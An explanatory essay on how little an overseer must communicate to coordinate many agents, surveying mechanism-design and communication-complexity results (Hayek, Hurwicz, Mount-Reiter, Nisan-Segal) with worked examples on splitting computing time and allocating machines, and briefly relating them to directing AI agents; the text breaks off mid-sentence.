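# How little an overseer must communicate to steer many AI agents correctly

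## What does it mean to steer many agents with few messages?

An overseer is a person, firm or computer system that directs many agents, and it can rarely tell each of them everything. To get the joint outcome it wants, such as a day's deliveries with as little driving as possible, it sends signals like a price, a spending limit or a score for good work. The agents then choose for themselves. Economists have asked since the 1940s how short these signals can be while the agents still choose correctly, and computer scientists later studied the same question with their own methods. AI systems now write and run code, manage inboxes and place trades for people, as Bergemann, Koh and Morris note in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026), so the question applies to directing them too.

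Agents sometimes can't send everything, because the information is too complex for the channel or a decision is due before everyone has finished communicating. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) identifies both limits for AI agents. *Communication in Economic Mechanisms* (Segal, 2006) gives the example of a bidder in an auction of many items, who would have to state a value for every possible bundle, which means more than a million values for 20 items. Agents may also have to spend effort to work out their own preferences, and others can exploit whatever an agent reveals.

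Steering many agents requires communicating two kinds of information. The first is local knowledge, meaning facts that only one agent has, such as a driver's knowledge that a street is closed. The second is goal information, meaning what the agents must learn from the overseer about which outcomes it wants. For instance, a driver may need to know whether a late parcel is worse than a damaged one, and can't learn this by observing the streets. A method that communicates one kind of information well may not help with the other.

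### Twelve hours of computing

A small example shows what a short signal can do about local knowledge. Three agents share 12 hours on a computer. Agent *i* gains aᵢ·x − x²/2 from x hours, so each further hour helps it less than the one before. The number aᵢ is 10 for agent 1, 8 for agent 2 and 6 for agent 3, and each agent knows only its own. The overseer wants the split with the largest total gain. Economists call such an outcome efficient. (Where benefits cannot be added up, an outcome is efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing.)

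The overseer announces a price of 4 per hour. An agent that treats the price as a cost keeps asking for time as long as extra time gains it more than 4 per hour. With x hours, extra time gains aᵢ − x per hour, so the agent stops at x = aᵢ − 4.

| Agent | aᵢ | Hours at a price of 4 | Gain | Gain from an equal share of 4 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 42 | 32 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 24 | 24 |
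| 3 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| Total | | 12 | 76 | 72 |

The requests add up to the 12 hours available, and the total gain is 76. An overseer who knew nothing about the agents and split the time equally would get 72.

At the price of 4, each of the three agents stops where a little more time is worth 4 per hour to it, so moving time from one agent to another cannot raise the total. No agent had to know another's number. Agent 1 never learned that the other numbers were 8 and 6, or even that there were two other agents. It could not have worked out those numbers from the price, because the price, (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ − 12)/3, depends only on the sum of the three numbers. Agents with 9, 8 and 7 would face the same price of 4 and ask for 5, 4 and 3 hours.

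The overseer, by contrast, sees each request. If it knows the form of the gain function, it can add 4 to each request to recover every aᵢ. If it had metered only total use, it would have learned only the sum of the aᵢ.

An overseer who doesn't already know that the right price is 4 has to search for it. At a price of 3 the agents ask for 15 hours, which is too many, and at a price of 5 they ask for 9, which is too few. These failed attempts are messages too, so a count that omits them understates the communication needed.

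On the blog Knowledge Problem, the economist Lynne Kiesling (2026) describes electricity systems that coordinate thermostats, water heaters and car chargers through a price instead of individual orders. In some, an administrator computes the price from past costs and forecasts and sends it out. In others, the devices submit bids, which set the price every few minutes. A year-long trial of the bidding kind on the Olympic Peninsula, in the US state of Washington, covered more than a hundred households. The market kept demand within the local power line's capacity limit, which varied between 500 and 1,500 kilowatts, and the devices that responded did not need information about that limit. Households on the real-time price cut their peak demand by 15 to 17 percent.

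### From central planning to message spaces

The question began as a political argument over whether a complex economy needs market prices. Around 1920 the economist Ludwig von Mises maintained that it does. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner answered that central planners could in principle copy the market and even correct its failures, as Maskin recounts in *Friedrich von Hayek and mechanism design* (2015).

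*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues that finding the best use of resources would be a problem of pure logic if one mind had all the facts, but that the relevant knowledge is "not given to anyone in its totality". Much of it concerns particular circumstances, such as a machine standing half idle or a ship about to sail with an empty hold, and statistics lose these details when they lump unlike things together. Hayek preferred leaving decisions with the people on the spot, and sending them the little they still need from outside, to bringing all this knowledge to a central board. He held that prices convey this outside information. A manufacturer has to know how much scarcer a material has become relative to others, but not why. Hayek compared the producer to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials.

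Hayek's claim was about how little people need to know, but he didn't measure how much that is. He also compared the market only with a planner who collects all the information. Segal points out that this leaves open how prices compare with all other possible procedures.

According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), Leonid Hurwicz in 1960 defined a mechanism as a communication system in which participants send messages to one another or to a message centre, and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. Markets and planning offices both fit this definition, so they can be compared by how much communication they need. *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* (Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren, 2013) quotes Hurwicz's remark that a command system needs a much larger language than a market but finishes after two exchanges, while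 price adjustment may go on for a long time. Early work in this tradition set incentives aside and assumed that participants would follow the rules.

An overseer who posts prices for AI agents resembles Lange's planner more than anyone in Hayek's market, because nobody in that market sets prices deliberately. This difference hardly affects the amount of communication needed. Dobzinski and colleagues observe that Lange and Lerner's schemes can essentially simulate a free market, so the two have the same informational abilities.

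### How to measure a message

The set of all messages that a procedure may use is its message space. There are two common ways to state its size.

Computer scientists measure communication in bits, where one bit answers one yes-or-no question. Picking one of M possible messages takes log₂ M bits. If the overseer of the 12 hours uses only whole-number prices from 0 to 15, it has 16 possible messages and needs 4 bits to send one. Segal uses a small example to show how agents can need fewer bits. Two agents each value an object at 0, 1, 2 or 3, and it should go to whoever values it more. If both report their values, that takes 2 bits each, or 4 in all. But agent 1 can instead say only "low" (0 or 1) or "high" (2 or 3), and agent 2 can then name the winner. After "low", agent 2 takes the object unless its own value is 0. After "high", it takes the object only if its own value is 3. The object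 always goes to an agent who values it at least as much as the other does, and the exchange takes 2 bits in all.

Economists have usually counted real numbers instead. If values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, no finite list of messages is enough to get every case exactly right, so they count how many numbers a message contains, which is called the dimension of the message space. The price of computing time has dimension one. Because two numbers can be combined into one by alternating their digits, which would halve the count without reducing the information sent, the theorems admit only procedures in which messages vary continuously. In practice, people round the numbers. In Segal's problem with values between 0 and 1, getting within ε of the best outcome takes at least log₂(1/ε) bits, or about ten bits for an accuracy of one thousandth. Dobzinski and colleagues see no conceptual significance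 in the choice between bits and real numbers.

The size also depends on what the message has to achieve. *Finding* a good outcome means starting from scattered knowledge and ending with a decision. In *verifying* one, a hypothetical oracle that knows everything announces a message and a proposed outcome, and each agent accepts or rejects using only its own knowledge. If all accept, even an outsider who knows nothing can be sure that the proposal is right. Any procedure that finds the outcome also yields a way to verify it, because the oracle can read out the finished conversation and each agent can check its own lines. Finding an outcome therefore takes at least as much communication as verifying it.

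In the computing example, the oracle announces a price of 4 and the split 6, 4, 2. Each agent checks only whether its share is the best it could choose at that price. All three accept, which proves that no other split of the 12 hours gives a higher total gain. Each agent has confirmed that its gain minus 4 times its share is at least as large under the proposed split as under any other. When the three comparisons are added, the price terms cancel because both splits use 12 hours, so the other split's total gain cannot exceed the proposed split's 76. Economists call prices that pass this test supporting prices. The equal split has no supporting price, because agent 1 would accept 4 hours only at a price of 6, agent 2 only at 4 and agent 3 only at 2.

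The overseer can send even less if the agents need no proof that the split is correct. *Coordination Complexity* (Cummings, Ligett and colleagues, 2015) studies a coordinator who knows the whole problem and broadcasts one message, from which each agent works out its own part using its own data. The paper assumes that the agents follow the protocol faithfully. Under that assumption, one number, the price, is enough to split the 12 hours. A message that also lets the agents verify the split can contain three numbers, the price and two of the shares, because the third share follows from the total. The agents would also send three numbers if they reported a₁, a₂ and a₃ outright, but only because a single number describes each agent in this example. An agent with an irregular gain curve would have far more to report, while the price and two shares would still be three numbers. Showing that no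 smaller message could verify the split would require a separate proof.

A price alone does not always determine what each agent should do. Cummings and colleagues point out that prices can leave many agents indifferent between several options, and someone then has to break the ties in a coordinated way. The example avoids this problem because its curved gain gives each agent exactly one best request at every price.

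### When the overseer must also send the standard

In all of this, the price carried no information about what counts as a good outcome, and it did not need to. The economist chooses efficiency as the standard before the analysis starts, and efficiency is defined by the participants' own ends, "whose relative importance only these individuals know", as Hayek wrote. Each participant therefore already knows part of the standard. This matters because, as Segal shows, prices can verify goals that are "congruent" with the agents' private preferences but not, for example, that an object has gone to the agent who values it *less*.

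An AI agent often has no such piece of its own. If agent 1 were a program, the 10 in its gain would partly reflect local knowledge, such as how much faster the job runs with more computing. The rest would reflect how much the overseer cares about the job, which the program knows only from its training or instructions. Suppose something went wrong there, and the number should have been 4 to match what the overseer wants. The agents still ask for 6, 4 and 2 hours at a price of 4, the requests still add up to 12, and all three agents still accept. But measured by what the overseer wants, the total gain is now 40, compared with 48 for an equal split and 52 for the best split of 2, 6 and 4 hours. The price coordinated the agents perfectly on the wrong standard, and the result was worse than with no coordination at all. The verification test could not have caught the error, because each agent checks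 its share against the number it was given.

Applying the economic results to AI is therefore an inference, and it requires the premise that the agents' gains already express what the overseer wants. In *Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (2025), a planner puts a price on the loss to the whole system, and each agent subtracts its own private costs, which the planner never needs to know. The paper uses "alignment" to mean alignment with the planner's objective, and it states openly that whether this objective reflects human values is outside its scope. Bergemann and colleagues drop a different assumption. Their designer does not know what the AI agents prefer, because those preferences emerge from training that nobody fully understands, but the human's own payoff is still a fixed part of the model.

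In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a message about the goal itself, unlike the price of 4, which carried no information about the goal. A designer has preferences over outcomes that the agent does not know. The designer encodes some information about these preferences in a message of k bits, from which the agent constructs a proxy reward, a score that only approximates what the designer wants. The agent then does whatever scores highest. Because the agent already knows its environment thoroughly, the designer can use all k bits to describe the goal rather than local facts.

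## What is the smallest message that coordinates agents with private knowledge?

In the computing example, one price and two of the shares were enough to verify the best split. In the 1970s Leonid Hurwicz, and also Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, proved that in a broad class of economies, no message smaller than competitive prices and the trades they support can verify an efficient outcome. Segal states this minimum as exactly n(l − 1) real numbers for n agents and l goods.

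The theorem concerns an exchange economy, in which each agent starts with some of each good, has private preferences over bundles of goods, and can trade. Preferences are convex, which roughly means agents prefer mixtures to extremes, and smooth, so the rate at which an agent would swap one good for another changes gradually. Each agent cares only about its own bundle. The outcome must be efficient, and the competitive procedure also leaves nobody worse off than at the start. Efficiency alone would be too easy to achieve, since giving everything to agent 1 is efficient and, as Segal points out, takes no communication. It is efficient because nobody else can gain without agent 1 losing.

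Marschak (2006), in *Organization Structure*, shows where the count comes from. Only relative prices matter, so one good can serve as money with a price of 1, which leaves l − 1 prices to announce. The message also proposes trades. Whatever some agents receive, others must give up, so the last agent's trades follow from everyone else's. Each of the other n − 1 agents has to pay for what it receives, so its trade in the money good follows from its l − 1 other trades. That makes

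(l − 1) + (n − 1)(l − 1) = n(l − 1).

If computing time and money are the two goods, three agents need 3 × 1 = 3 numbers, the price and two shares. A thousand agents trading 50 goods need 1,000 × 49 = 49,000 numbers, of which 49 are prices and the rest are trades. Adding agents doesn't increase the number of prices. If the agents instead reported their full preferences, each would have to describe a whole function, and no fixed number of real numbers is enough to describe every possible function.

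Marschak also describes a firm, which is closer to an overseer's situation. An allocator knows how much the firm has of each of L resources, and each manager privately knows how its own activities turn resources into profit. If there are n people, including the allocator, a message giving L prices and the amount of each resource for each of the n − 1 managers contains nL numbers, and no suitably smooth procedure can use fewer. The message stays the same length even if a manager runs hundreds of activities. In the computing example, everyone knew there were 12 hours. If only the overseer knew that, the message would grow from three numbers to four.

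Applying this count to AI agents that share processors and memory is again an inference. It requires that the agents' gains reflect what the overseer wants, that extra resources bring diminishing returns, and that no agent's work helps or harms another's.

### Why three agents need three numbers

The computing example can be used to prove that no smaller message is enough. Suppose each aᵢ can be anywhere between 5 and 10, so the best split always gives every agent some time. A split of the 12 hours is best exactly when a little more time is worth the same to all three agents, that is, when a₁ − x₁ = a₂ − x₂ = a₃ − x₃.

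Suppose the overseer shortens the message by announcing only the split, 6, 4 and 2 hours, without a price. This split is best when the agents' numbers are 10, 8 and 6, and also when they are 9, 7 and 5, so the agents must accept it in both cases. But each agent sees only its own number, so agent 1 must accept whenever its number is 9, whatever numbers the others have. Likewise, agents 2 and 3 must accept when their numbers are 8 and 6. All three therefore also accept when the numbers are 9, 8 and 6, even though the split then gives a total gain of 70, while 5⅓, 4⅓ and 2⅓ hours would give 70⅓. Announcing the price as well prevents this mistake, because agent 1 would accept only at the second case's price of 3, and agents 2 and 3 only at the first case's price of 4.

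The same reasoning works for any message, with or without prices. Suppose two profiles, a = (a₁, a₂, a₃) and a′ = (a₁′, a₂′, a₃′), share a message that leads to the split x.

1. Agent 1 accepts the message at a₁′, and agents 2 and 3 accept it at a₂ and a₃, so all three accept it in the mixed profile (a₁′, a₂, a₃).
2. The procedure never verifies a wrong split, so x must be best in the mixed profile too. Hence a₁′ − x₁ = a₂ − x₂.
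3. Since x is also best in the original profile, a₁ − x₁ = a₂ − x₂. Therefore a₁′ = a₁.
4. Repeating the swap with agents 2 and 3 gives a₂′ = a₂ and a₃′ = a₃, so the two profiles were the same all along.

Every profile therefore needs its own message. The profiles fill a three-dimensional cube, so the messages must have at least three dimensions, and a message consisting of the price and two shares has exactly three. Economists say such a set of profiles has the uniqueness property, and computer scientists call it a fooling set. Marschak notes that the two fields came up with the idea independently.

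For larger economies, the argument needs only a small family of preferences, because a procedure that works for every economy must work for that family. The usual choice is the Cobb-Douglas family, in which an agent's benefit is the product of the quantities it holds, each raised to a power, with the powers adding up to 1. Each agent has l − 1 powers that can vary freely, so n agents have n(l − 1). No two of these economies can share a message, which gives the lower bound in the theorem.

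A lower bound on message size allows ties, such as the one between the price message and a full report of a₁, a₂ and a₃ in the computing example. But Jordan (1982), in *The competitive allocation process is informationally efficient uniquely*, proved that for exchange economies in general, the competitive procedure is the only decentralised one that always reaches an efficient outcome, leaves each agent at least as well off as it began, satisfies certain regularity conditions, and uses the smallest message space that these requirements allow. An overseer distributing resources that its agents never owned may not need to leave each agent at least as well off as it began, and without that requirement the theorem doesn't apply. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), which uses the theorem to help explain why capitalism persists, aptly calls it "a dimension-counting theorem".

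### Packing several numbers into one

Counting the numbers in a message is meaningful only under the continuity condition, because without it one number can encode three. For example, alternating the digits of the price 4.00 and the shares 6.00 and 4.00 gives 464.000000, and anyone who knows the method can recover all three numbers from it.

Packing the numbers this way can turn a small change in price into a large change in the message. If the price falls from 4.00 to 3.99 and the shares stay the same, the message falls by about 99, from 464.000000 to 364.900900. The continuity condition rules out such jumps by requiring that an agent can answer with a slightly different message when its circumstances change slightly. The trick also fails if there is any error in transmission. If 464.000000 arrives as 463.999999, it unpacks into a price of 4.99 and shares of 6.99 and 3.99.

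Peano's space-filling curve passes through every point of a cube, so a single number, the position along the curve, identifies three numbers, and these vary continuously as the position changes. To exclude this, Marschak explains, a theorem that restricts the unpacking must require more than continuity. It can, for instance, limit how far the unpacked numbers may move for a given change in the message. Mount and Reiter's result depends on such choices. Walker (1977), in *On the informational size of message spaces*, compared several definitions of informational efficiency and found that the result holds under some, including the one Walker considers intuitively best, and fails under others.

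The continuity condition also excludes some sensible messages. Nisan and Segal observe that it doesn't allow agents to communicate discrete allocations, such as "agent 2 gets the object", so the classical theorems cannot rule out a procedure that uses such messages to reach efficiency without revealing prices. Segal describes their own approach as measuring the distance between two messages by how different the circumstances are in which agents would accept them. Under that measure, packing gains nothing, and no procedure has to be excluded in advance.

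The dimension of a message still matters when its numbers are rounded, as they are in practice. With a million possible messages, a procedure that sends three numbers can distinguish 100 levels of each, while one that sends six can distinguish only 10. Hurwicz and Marschak (2003), in *Comparing finite mechanisms*, proved a general version for two procedures that lead to the same action. If the rounding is fine enough, and the procedure that sends more numbers has no more possible messages than the other, its largest error is greater. According to Segal, a message of d numbers rounded to an accuracy of ε takes roughly d × log₂(1/ε) bits, so three numbers accurate to a thousandth take about 30 bits.

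### Finding the price

So far the count covers only the final message, which all the agents accept, and not the communication needed to find it. The overseer could read out rounded messages one after another until everyone agreed, but going through a million of them would take far more communication than the final message alone.

The overseer could instead guess a price and correct it. Suppose the overseer starts at a price of 2 and raises it by 0.2 for every hour the agents request beyond the 12 available. At a price of p, they request 24 − 3p hours in total.

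| Announcement | Price | Hours requested | Excess over 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 18 | 6 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 14.4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 3.68 | 12.96 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 3.87 | 12.38 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 3.95 | 12.15 | 0.15 |

Each correction leaves 40 percent of the remaining distance to the correct price of 4, so the price never reaches 4 exactly. After six corrections it is within a hundredth. By then the overseer has announced seven prices and received 18 requests, a total of 25 numbers, compared with three in the message that verifies the result.

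The step of 0.2 was a lucky choice. A step of one third would have brought the price to 4 in a single correction, while a step of two thirds would have made it alternate between 2 and 6 forever. To choose a good step, the overseer has to know that total requests fall by three hours whenever the price rises by 1. It could work this out here from the first two rounds, because the relationship is a straight line.

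This extra information grows quickly with the number of goods. When there are more than two goods, raising each price in proportion to the excess demand for that good may never lead to an equilibrium. Rules modelled on Newton's method do converge, but they also require the rate at which excess demand for each good responds to every price. For 50 goods, that means 49 excess demands and 49 × 49 = 2,401 rates of response. Simon and Saari (1978) proved in *Effective Price Mechanisms* that no convergent rule of this general kind can use substantially less information. Saari (1985) showed in *Iterative Price Mechanisms* that any step-by-step rule that uses only a finite amount of information about total excess demand fails to find an equilibrium in some economy, which can have as few as two goods.

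These results show what can go wrong in some economies within a large class, but the problems don't arise in the computing example. In an exchange economy, a change in prices also makes agents richer or poorer, so an agent that sells a good may want to keep more of it when its price rises. In the computing example, every agent asks for less when the price rises, so small enough steps always work. An overseer who writes the agents' scoring rules can aim for the same behaviour by using rules that have diminishing returns and subtract payments at a fixed rate, however much an agent has already spent.

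A small example by Reiter, which Marschak recounts, shows that finding an answer can take more communication than verifying it, even when no prices are involved. Each of two agents knows the slope and intercept of one straight line, and the goal is to find the height at which the lines cross. Two numbers, the coordinates of the crossing point, are enough to verify the answer, since each agent can check that the point lies on its own line. But if the height is read directly from the message, no smooth rule for adjusting only those two numbers reliably moves towards the crossing point, even from nearby. A rule with four numbers can do it, but this saves nothing over reporting both lines in full, which also takes four numbers.

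In later work that Marschak summarises, Jordan asked whether the price procedure is still the smallest once it has to be stable. The answer depends on what the agents send. In one version, the running message contains the current trades and each agent replies with the prices it would be willing to pay. These replies need n(l − 1) numbers with or without stability. In versions where the replies contain trades as well as prices, they have to become very large, and the price procedure may lose its advantage. *Locally Stable Price Mechanisms* identifies a variant of Newton's method that needs the least information about excess demand among rules that are stable near an equilibrium. According to *On the local convergence of economic mechanisms* (1986), approximate, local information about the economy can be used to repair unstable procedures.

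Letting agents respond to one another can also reduce the communication needed. For two allocation problems, Dobzinski and colleagues proved that finding a nearly efficient outcome takes exponentially more communication when all agents must send their messages simultaneously than when they can interact over a modest number of rounds.

### What fails with increasing returns

The theorem assumes that goods can be divided freely, that agents follow the rules, that they affect one another only through trade, and that returns diminish. Some departures from these assumptions change the result little. For public goods, which everybody uses at once, Segal finds that the smallest message gives each agent a personal price and still contains finitely many numbers. The result fails under other departures, and Marschak lists several papers on efficient allocation over time in which no finite number of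 real numbers is enough.

Xavier Calsamiglia proved in 1977 that increasing returns have the same effect, and the mixing argument shows why. Suppose two agents share the 12 hours. For any gain function agent 1 has, we can choose one for agent 2 that makes the total gain the same for every split. For example, if agent 1 gains 20x − x²/2 from x hours, let agent 2 gain 8y + y²/2 from y hours, and the total is always 168. Agent 2 has increasing returns because each further hour is worth more to it than the one before.

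Take a second pair of this kind, built on a different curve g′, and suppose that both pairs share a message giving agent 1 x* hours. Then x* must also be best if agent 1 comes from the first pair and agent 2 from the second. The total for that mixture is g(x) − g′(x) plus a constant, so g − g′ is largest at x*. The total for the opposite mixture is g′(x) − g(x) plus a constant, so g − g′ is also smallest at x*. Its largest and smallest values are therefore equal, so g and g′ differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect any choice. Every curve therefore needs its own message, and no fixed number of real numbers can label all the curves without packing.

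Diminishing returns avoid this. If neither agent can have increasing returns, the only pairs with a constant total are straight lines, and these pairs differ only in their slope, which is the price.

*On the Informational Requirements of Decentralized Pareto-Satisfactory Mechanisms* (Tian, 2004) presents a result that contrasts sharply with Calsamiglia's. Its procedure sets prices equal to marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, and adds transfers between agents. The messages have a finite dimension, and the possible outcomes include every efficient one, even with increasing returns. But this does not rule out inefficient outcomes. Suppose two agents share 12 hours, and each gains x²/2 from x hours. If each gets 6 hours, a little more time is worth 6 per hour to both, so a price of 6 passes any test that looks only at small changes. Yet the total gain is 36, while giving all 12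 hours to one agent would yield 72.

An overseer who can tolerate a small error needs much less communication than Calsamiglia's theorem suggests. For two agents dividing a single good, Segal reports a procedure that gets within ε of the largest total gain using a number of bits proportional to 1/ε. Ten times the accuracy then takes about ten times as many bits, whereas a message of three rounded numbers would need only about ten more bits. This is a lot of communication compared with sending a price, but it is finite and often practical. Segal concludes that counting real numbers seriously overstates the difficulty in cases like this one.

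## When do prices become too long to send?

One price per good is enough when goods are divisible and returns diminish. But an overseer may also hand out things that come in whole units, such as machines or software licences, and an agent may gain nothing from one and a lot from two. Nisan and Segal (2006) proved in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* that, in these cases too, any procedure that finds the allocation with the largest total value also reveals prices that support it. This holds even if all the agents are honest and nobody mentions a price, but the list of prices can be enormous.

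### A broader kind of price

In this theorem a price can depend on who is buying, and two items together can cost more or less than the sum of their separate prices. Write uᵢ(k) for the value of allocation k to agent i, and pᵢ(k) for what agent i has to pay under k. The prices support k if, for every other allocation k′,

(1) uᵢ(k) − pᵢ(k) ≥ uᵢ(k′) − pᵢ(k′) for every agent i, and

(2) p₁(k) + p₂(k) + … ≥ p₁(k′) + p₂(k′) + …

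The first inequality means that no agent prefers another allocation at its own prices. The second means that a seller who collects the payments couldn't earn more from another allocation. When we add the inequalities, the prices cancel, as they did in the computing example, which proves that k has the largest total value. The second condition held automatically in that example because every split of 12 hours at a price of 4 brings in 48.

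Now take two machines, A and B, and two agents. Agent 1's job needs both machines at once. The pair is worth 3 to it, and a single machine is worth nothing. Agent 2's job runs on either machine, so A, B and the pair are each worth 2 to it. The best allocation gives both machines to agent 1, for a total value of 3. Any other allocation yields at most 2.

| Kind of price | Agent 1's prices for A, B, both | Agent 2's prices for A, B, both | What happens |
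| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One price per machine | 1.5, 1.5, 3 | 1.5, 1.5, 3 | Agent 2 wants a machine too |
| Common bundle prices | 2, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 3 | Both agents accept, but selling the machines separately would bring in 4 |
| Personal bundle prices | 0, 0, 3 | 2, 2, 2 | Both conditions hold |

No other pair of per-machine prices does better. Agent 2 stays away only if each machine costs at least 2, and then the pair costs at least 4, which is more than agent 1 will pay.

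Common bundle prices of 2, 2 and 3 solve that problem, since agent 1 is willing to pay 3 for the pair and agent 2 has nothing to gain. But they fail the second condition because they don't prove that the allocation is best. If machine A alone were worth 2 to agent 1 and the pair were still worth 3, both agents would accept the same prices and allocation, yet giving A to agent 1 and B to agent 2 would yield 4. Other common bundle prices fail as well, because each single machine must cost at least 2 and the pair at most 3.

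With personal bundle prices, selling the pair to agent 1 brings in 3, and every other allocation brings in at most 2. Personal prices that add up across machines would not work, because agent 2's price would again have to be at least 2 per machine, and selling it both would bring in at least 4. The prices must therefore be both personal and set per bundle. Blumrosen and Nisan's *Informational Limitations of Ascending Combinatorial Auctions* shows that auctions with rising prices also need both features to always reach the best allocation.

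### Why honest agents reveal prices anyway

Suppose the two agents simply talk. Agent 1 says that both machines together are worth at least 2 more to it than one or none. Agent 2 says that no set of machines is worth more than 2 to it. These two statements are enough to conclude that agent 1 should get both machines.

Neither agent named a price, but an outsider can work out prices from what they said. Agent 2's statement implies that no bundle is worth more than 2 to it, so we set its price for every bundle at 2. Agent 1's statement implies that it would lose at least 2 by giving up the pair, so we set its prices at 0 for nothing, 0 for a single machine and 2 for the pair. These two sets of prices together satisfy both conditions.

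The general proof does the same with any message that leads to an allocation k.

1. For each agent, collect all the valuations that are consistent with the message.
2. For each other allocation k′, find the most that any of these valuations would gain by moving from k to k′. Make k′ more expensive than k by exactly this amount. No agent then wants to move, so the first condition holds.
3. Each agent's messages depend only on its own valuation. The same message could therefore have come from agents who all had the valuations most favourable to k′. Since the procedure never picks a wrong allocation, k must be best even then, so the largest gains add up to no more than zero. This is the second condition.

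The prices thus lie on the edge of the set of valuations that the message does not rule out. Announcing supporting prices, in whatever form, is therefore the only way to verify a best allocation.

### A price for every bundle

L items can form 2ᴸ − 1 bundles of one or more items. Nisan and Segal proved that when valuations can take any form, the message must contain at least that many numbers, or one price per bundle. For 30 items, that is 1,073,741,823 numbers.

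As in the proof for increasing returns, we pair each valuation of agent 1 with a partner that makes all divisions equally good. In the machines example, the partner values A, B and the pair at 3 each, so every division yields 3. Because all the totals are equal, the inequalities become equalities, and each agent's prices must match its own values exactly, apart from a constant. Two different valuations then can't share a message, so the message must be as long as a complete description of agent 1's valuation.

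With two agents, no procedure for finding the best division needs much less communication than the simplest one, in which one agent reports its value for every bundle and the other picks the division. Nisan and Segal did not determine exactly how much communication is needed with more than two agents.

### What a small sacrifice buys

With general valuations, accepting a nearly best allocation does little to reduce the communication an overseer needs. Selling all the items as one bundle to the highest bidder always achieves at least 1/N of the best total value with N agents, because no agent can get more from its share than the highest bidder gets from everything. For two agents, guaranteeing more than half of the best total takes at least as many bits as there are ways to choose half of the items.

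Suppose each agent values any bundle of more than half the items at 1 and any bundle of fewer than half at 0. Bundles of exactly half the items are worth 0 or 1 in no particular pattern. The overseer can get a total value of 2 only by finding a split in which each agent values its half at 1. Any other split gives a total of at most 1. With 40 items, there are about 138 billion possible halves to ask about, and Nisan and Segal calculate that typing the answers would take 164 years. Computers could send them in under three minutes at a gigabit per second, but sending the answers for 60 items would take nearly four years at the same speed.

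With many agents, simple procedures can beat the single bundle, but the share they guarantee is still small. *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders* (Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang, 2025) gives the best guaranteed share as about 1/√L for L items, or a tenth for 100 items, when the number of bits sent grows like a fixed power of the number of items and agents rather than exponentially.

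The overseer can do far better if it knows something about the valuations in advance.

| What the overseer knows | Numbers needed for the best allocation | Share of the best total with modest communication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | At least 2ᴸ − 1 | Half, with two agents |
| Two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values | Exponentially many | Half |
| An item adds less value the more an agent already has | Exponentially many | Just over 63 percent, and 82 percent at most |
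| Items are substitutes | L | As close to all of it as desired |
| Items are identical | At least L | As close to all of it as desired |

Items are substitutes when raising one item's price never makes an agent drop another. Agent 2's machines are substitutes, since it switches to B if A becomes expensive. Agent 1's are not, because it has no use for B if A is too expensive to buy. With substitutes, one price per item always supports a best allocation, and Nisan and Segal showed that the agents can find it with modest communication even at high accuracy.

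Even with diminishing value, guaranteeing a share of the best total above 1 − 1/(2L) takes exponentially many bits. But the overseer can achieve half of the best total by going through the items in a fixed order and giving each one to the agent that reports the largest added value. This takes only one number per agent and item.

Identical items require little communication even when agents need several at once. Suppose two agents each value the whole supply at 1 and round their values to hundredths. An agent's value can rise in at most 100 steps as it gets more items, so it only has to report the quantities at which the steps occur. With 1,000 items, each quantity takes about 10 bits, and the full report takes about 1,000. With a million items, the full report takes about 2,000 bits. Rounding lowers the agents' combined value by at most 0.02. For a fixed accuracy, communication grows only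 like log L, where L is the number of items. But bringing the loss below 1/(4L) of the best total value takes at least L − 1 bits.

### Lists of permitted options

Prices are only one way to tell an agent what it may choose. Segal (2010), in *Nash implementation with little communication*, summarises a more general theorem from 2007. For a wide class of goals, the smallest message that verifies an outcome consists of the outcome and a budget set for each agent, which is a list of options the agent may choose from. An agent accepts if it likes nothing on its list better than the proposed outcome. A price of 4 per hour describes a list of every number of hours with its cost.

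A budget set can be a list of options, with no money involved. Suppose three agents have to share one of ten work plans, and the overseer wants a plan such that no other plan is better for all three. To show that plan 7 qualifies, an oracle that knows the agents' preferences puts each of the other nine plans on the list of an agent that likes it less than plan 7. Each agent checks only its own list and accepts if it prefers plan 7 to every plan there. If all three accept, no other plan is better for everyone, because each one is on the list of an agent that prefers plan 7. Sending the proposed plan and the lists takes 18 bits, while sending three full rankings of the plans would take 66.

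The lists can be too short or too long. If every list were empty, the agents would accept any plan, so their acceptance would prove nothing. If every agent had to check all nine plans, they would accept only when plan 7 was everyone's favourite, although the overseer would often be satisfied with less. The theorem's smallest messages use lists that are just long enough.

The theorem applies to goals that satisfy a condition called intersection monotonicity. Roughly, suppose an outcome stays acceptable if one agent comes to prefer option y to it, and also if that agent comes to prefer option z to it. Then it must stay acceptable if the agent comes to prefer both. Efficiency and stable matching both satisfy this condition. A matching is stable if no two agents would rather leave their partners for each other, and each agent's budget set is a list of possible partners.

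A list of permitted options can therefore be a minimal message. But the oracle knew the agents' preferences when it wrote the lists. An overseer who lists permitted tools without that knowledge has no such guarantee, and prices and limits can perform very differently when the overseer must set them under uncertainty.

Segal also concludes that prices, or budget sets more generally, are necessary because knowledge is dispersed, not because agents are selfish. If agents all know one another's preferences, multi-stage procedures can avoid revealing prices even when the agents are selfish.

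### Finding prices from total demand

Even where one price per item is enough, the overseer still has to find the prices. In an exchange economy, changes in agents' wealth could prevent price adjustment from finding them. Agents that subtract payments from gains, as in the machines example, avoid this problem.

*Computing Walrasian Equilibria* (Paes Leme and Wong, 2015) studies an overseer who announces a price for each item and sees only the total demand for each. If per-item prices that support an equilibrium exist, the overseer can find them with about n² announcements for n kinds of items, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the items are substitutes, about n announcements are enough. The number of announcements doesn't depend on the number of agents, which helps when agents far outnumber kinds of items. The paper's example is Berkeley, which has about 350 restaurants but more than 120,000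 people.

Their method looks for the lowest point of a function that adds the cost of the whole supply to the best gain each agent can make at the current prices. For the 12 hours of computing, this function is

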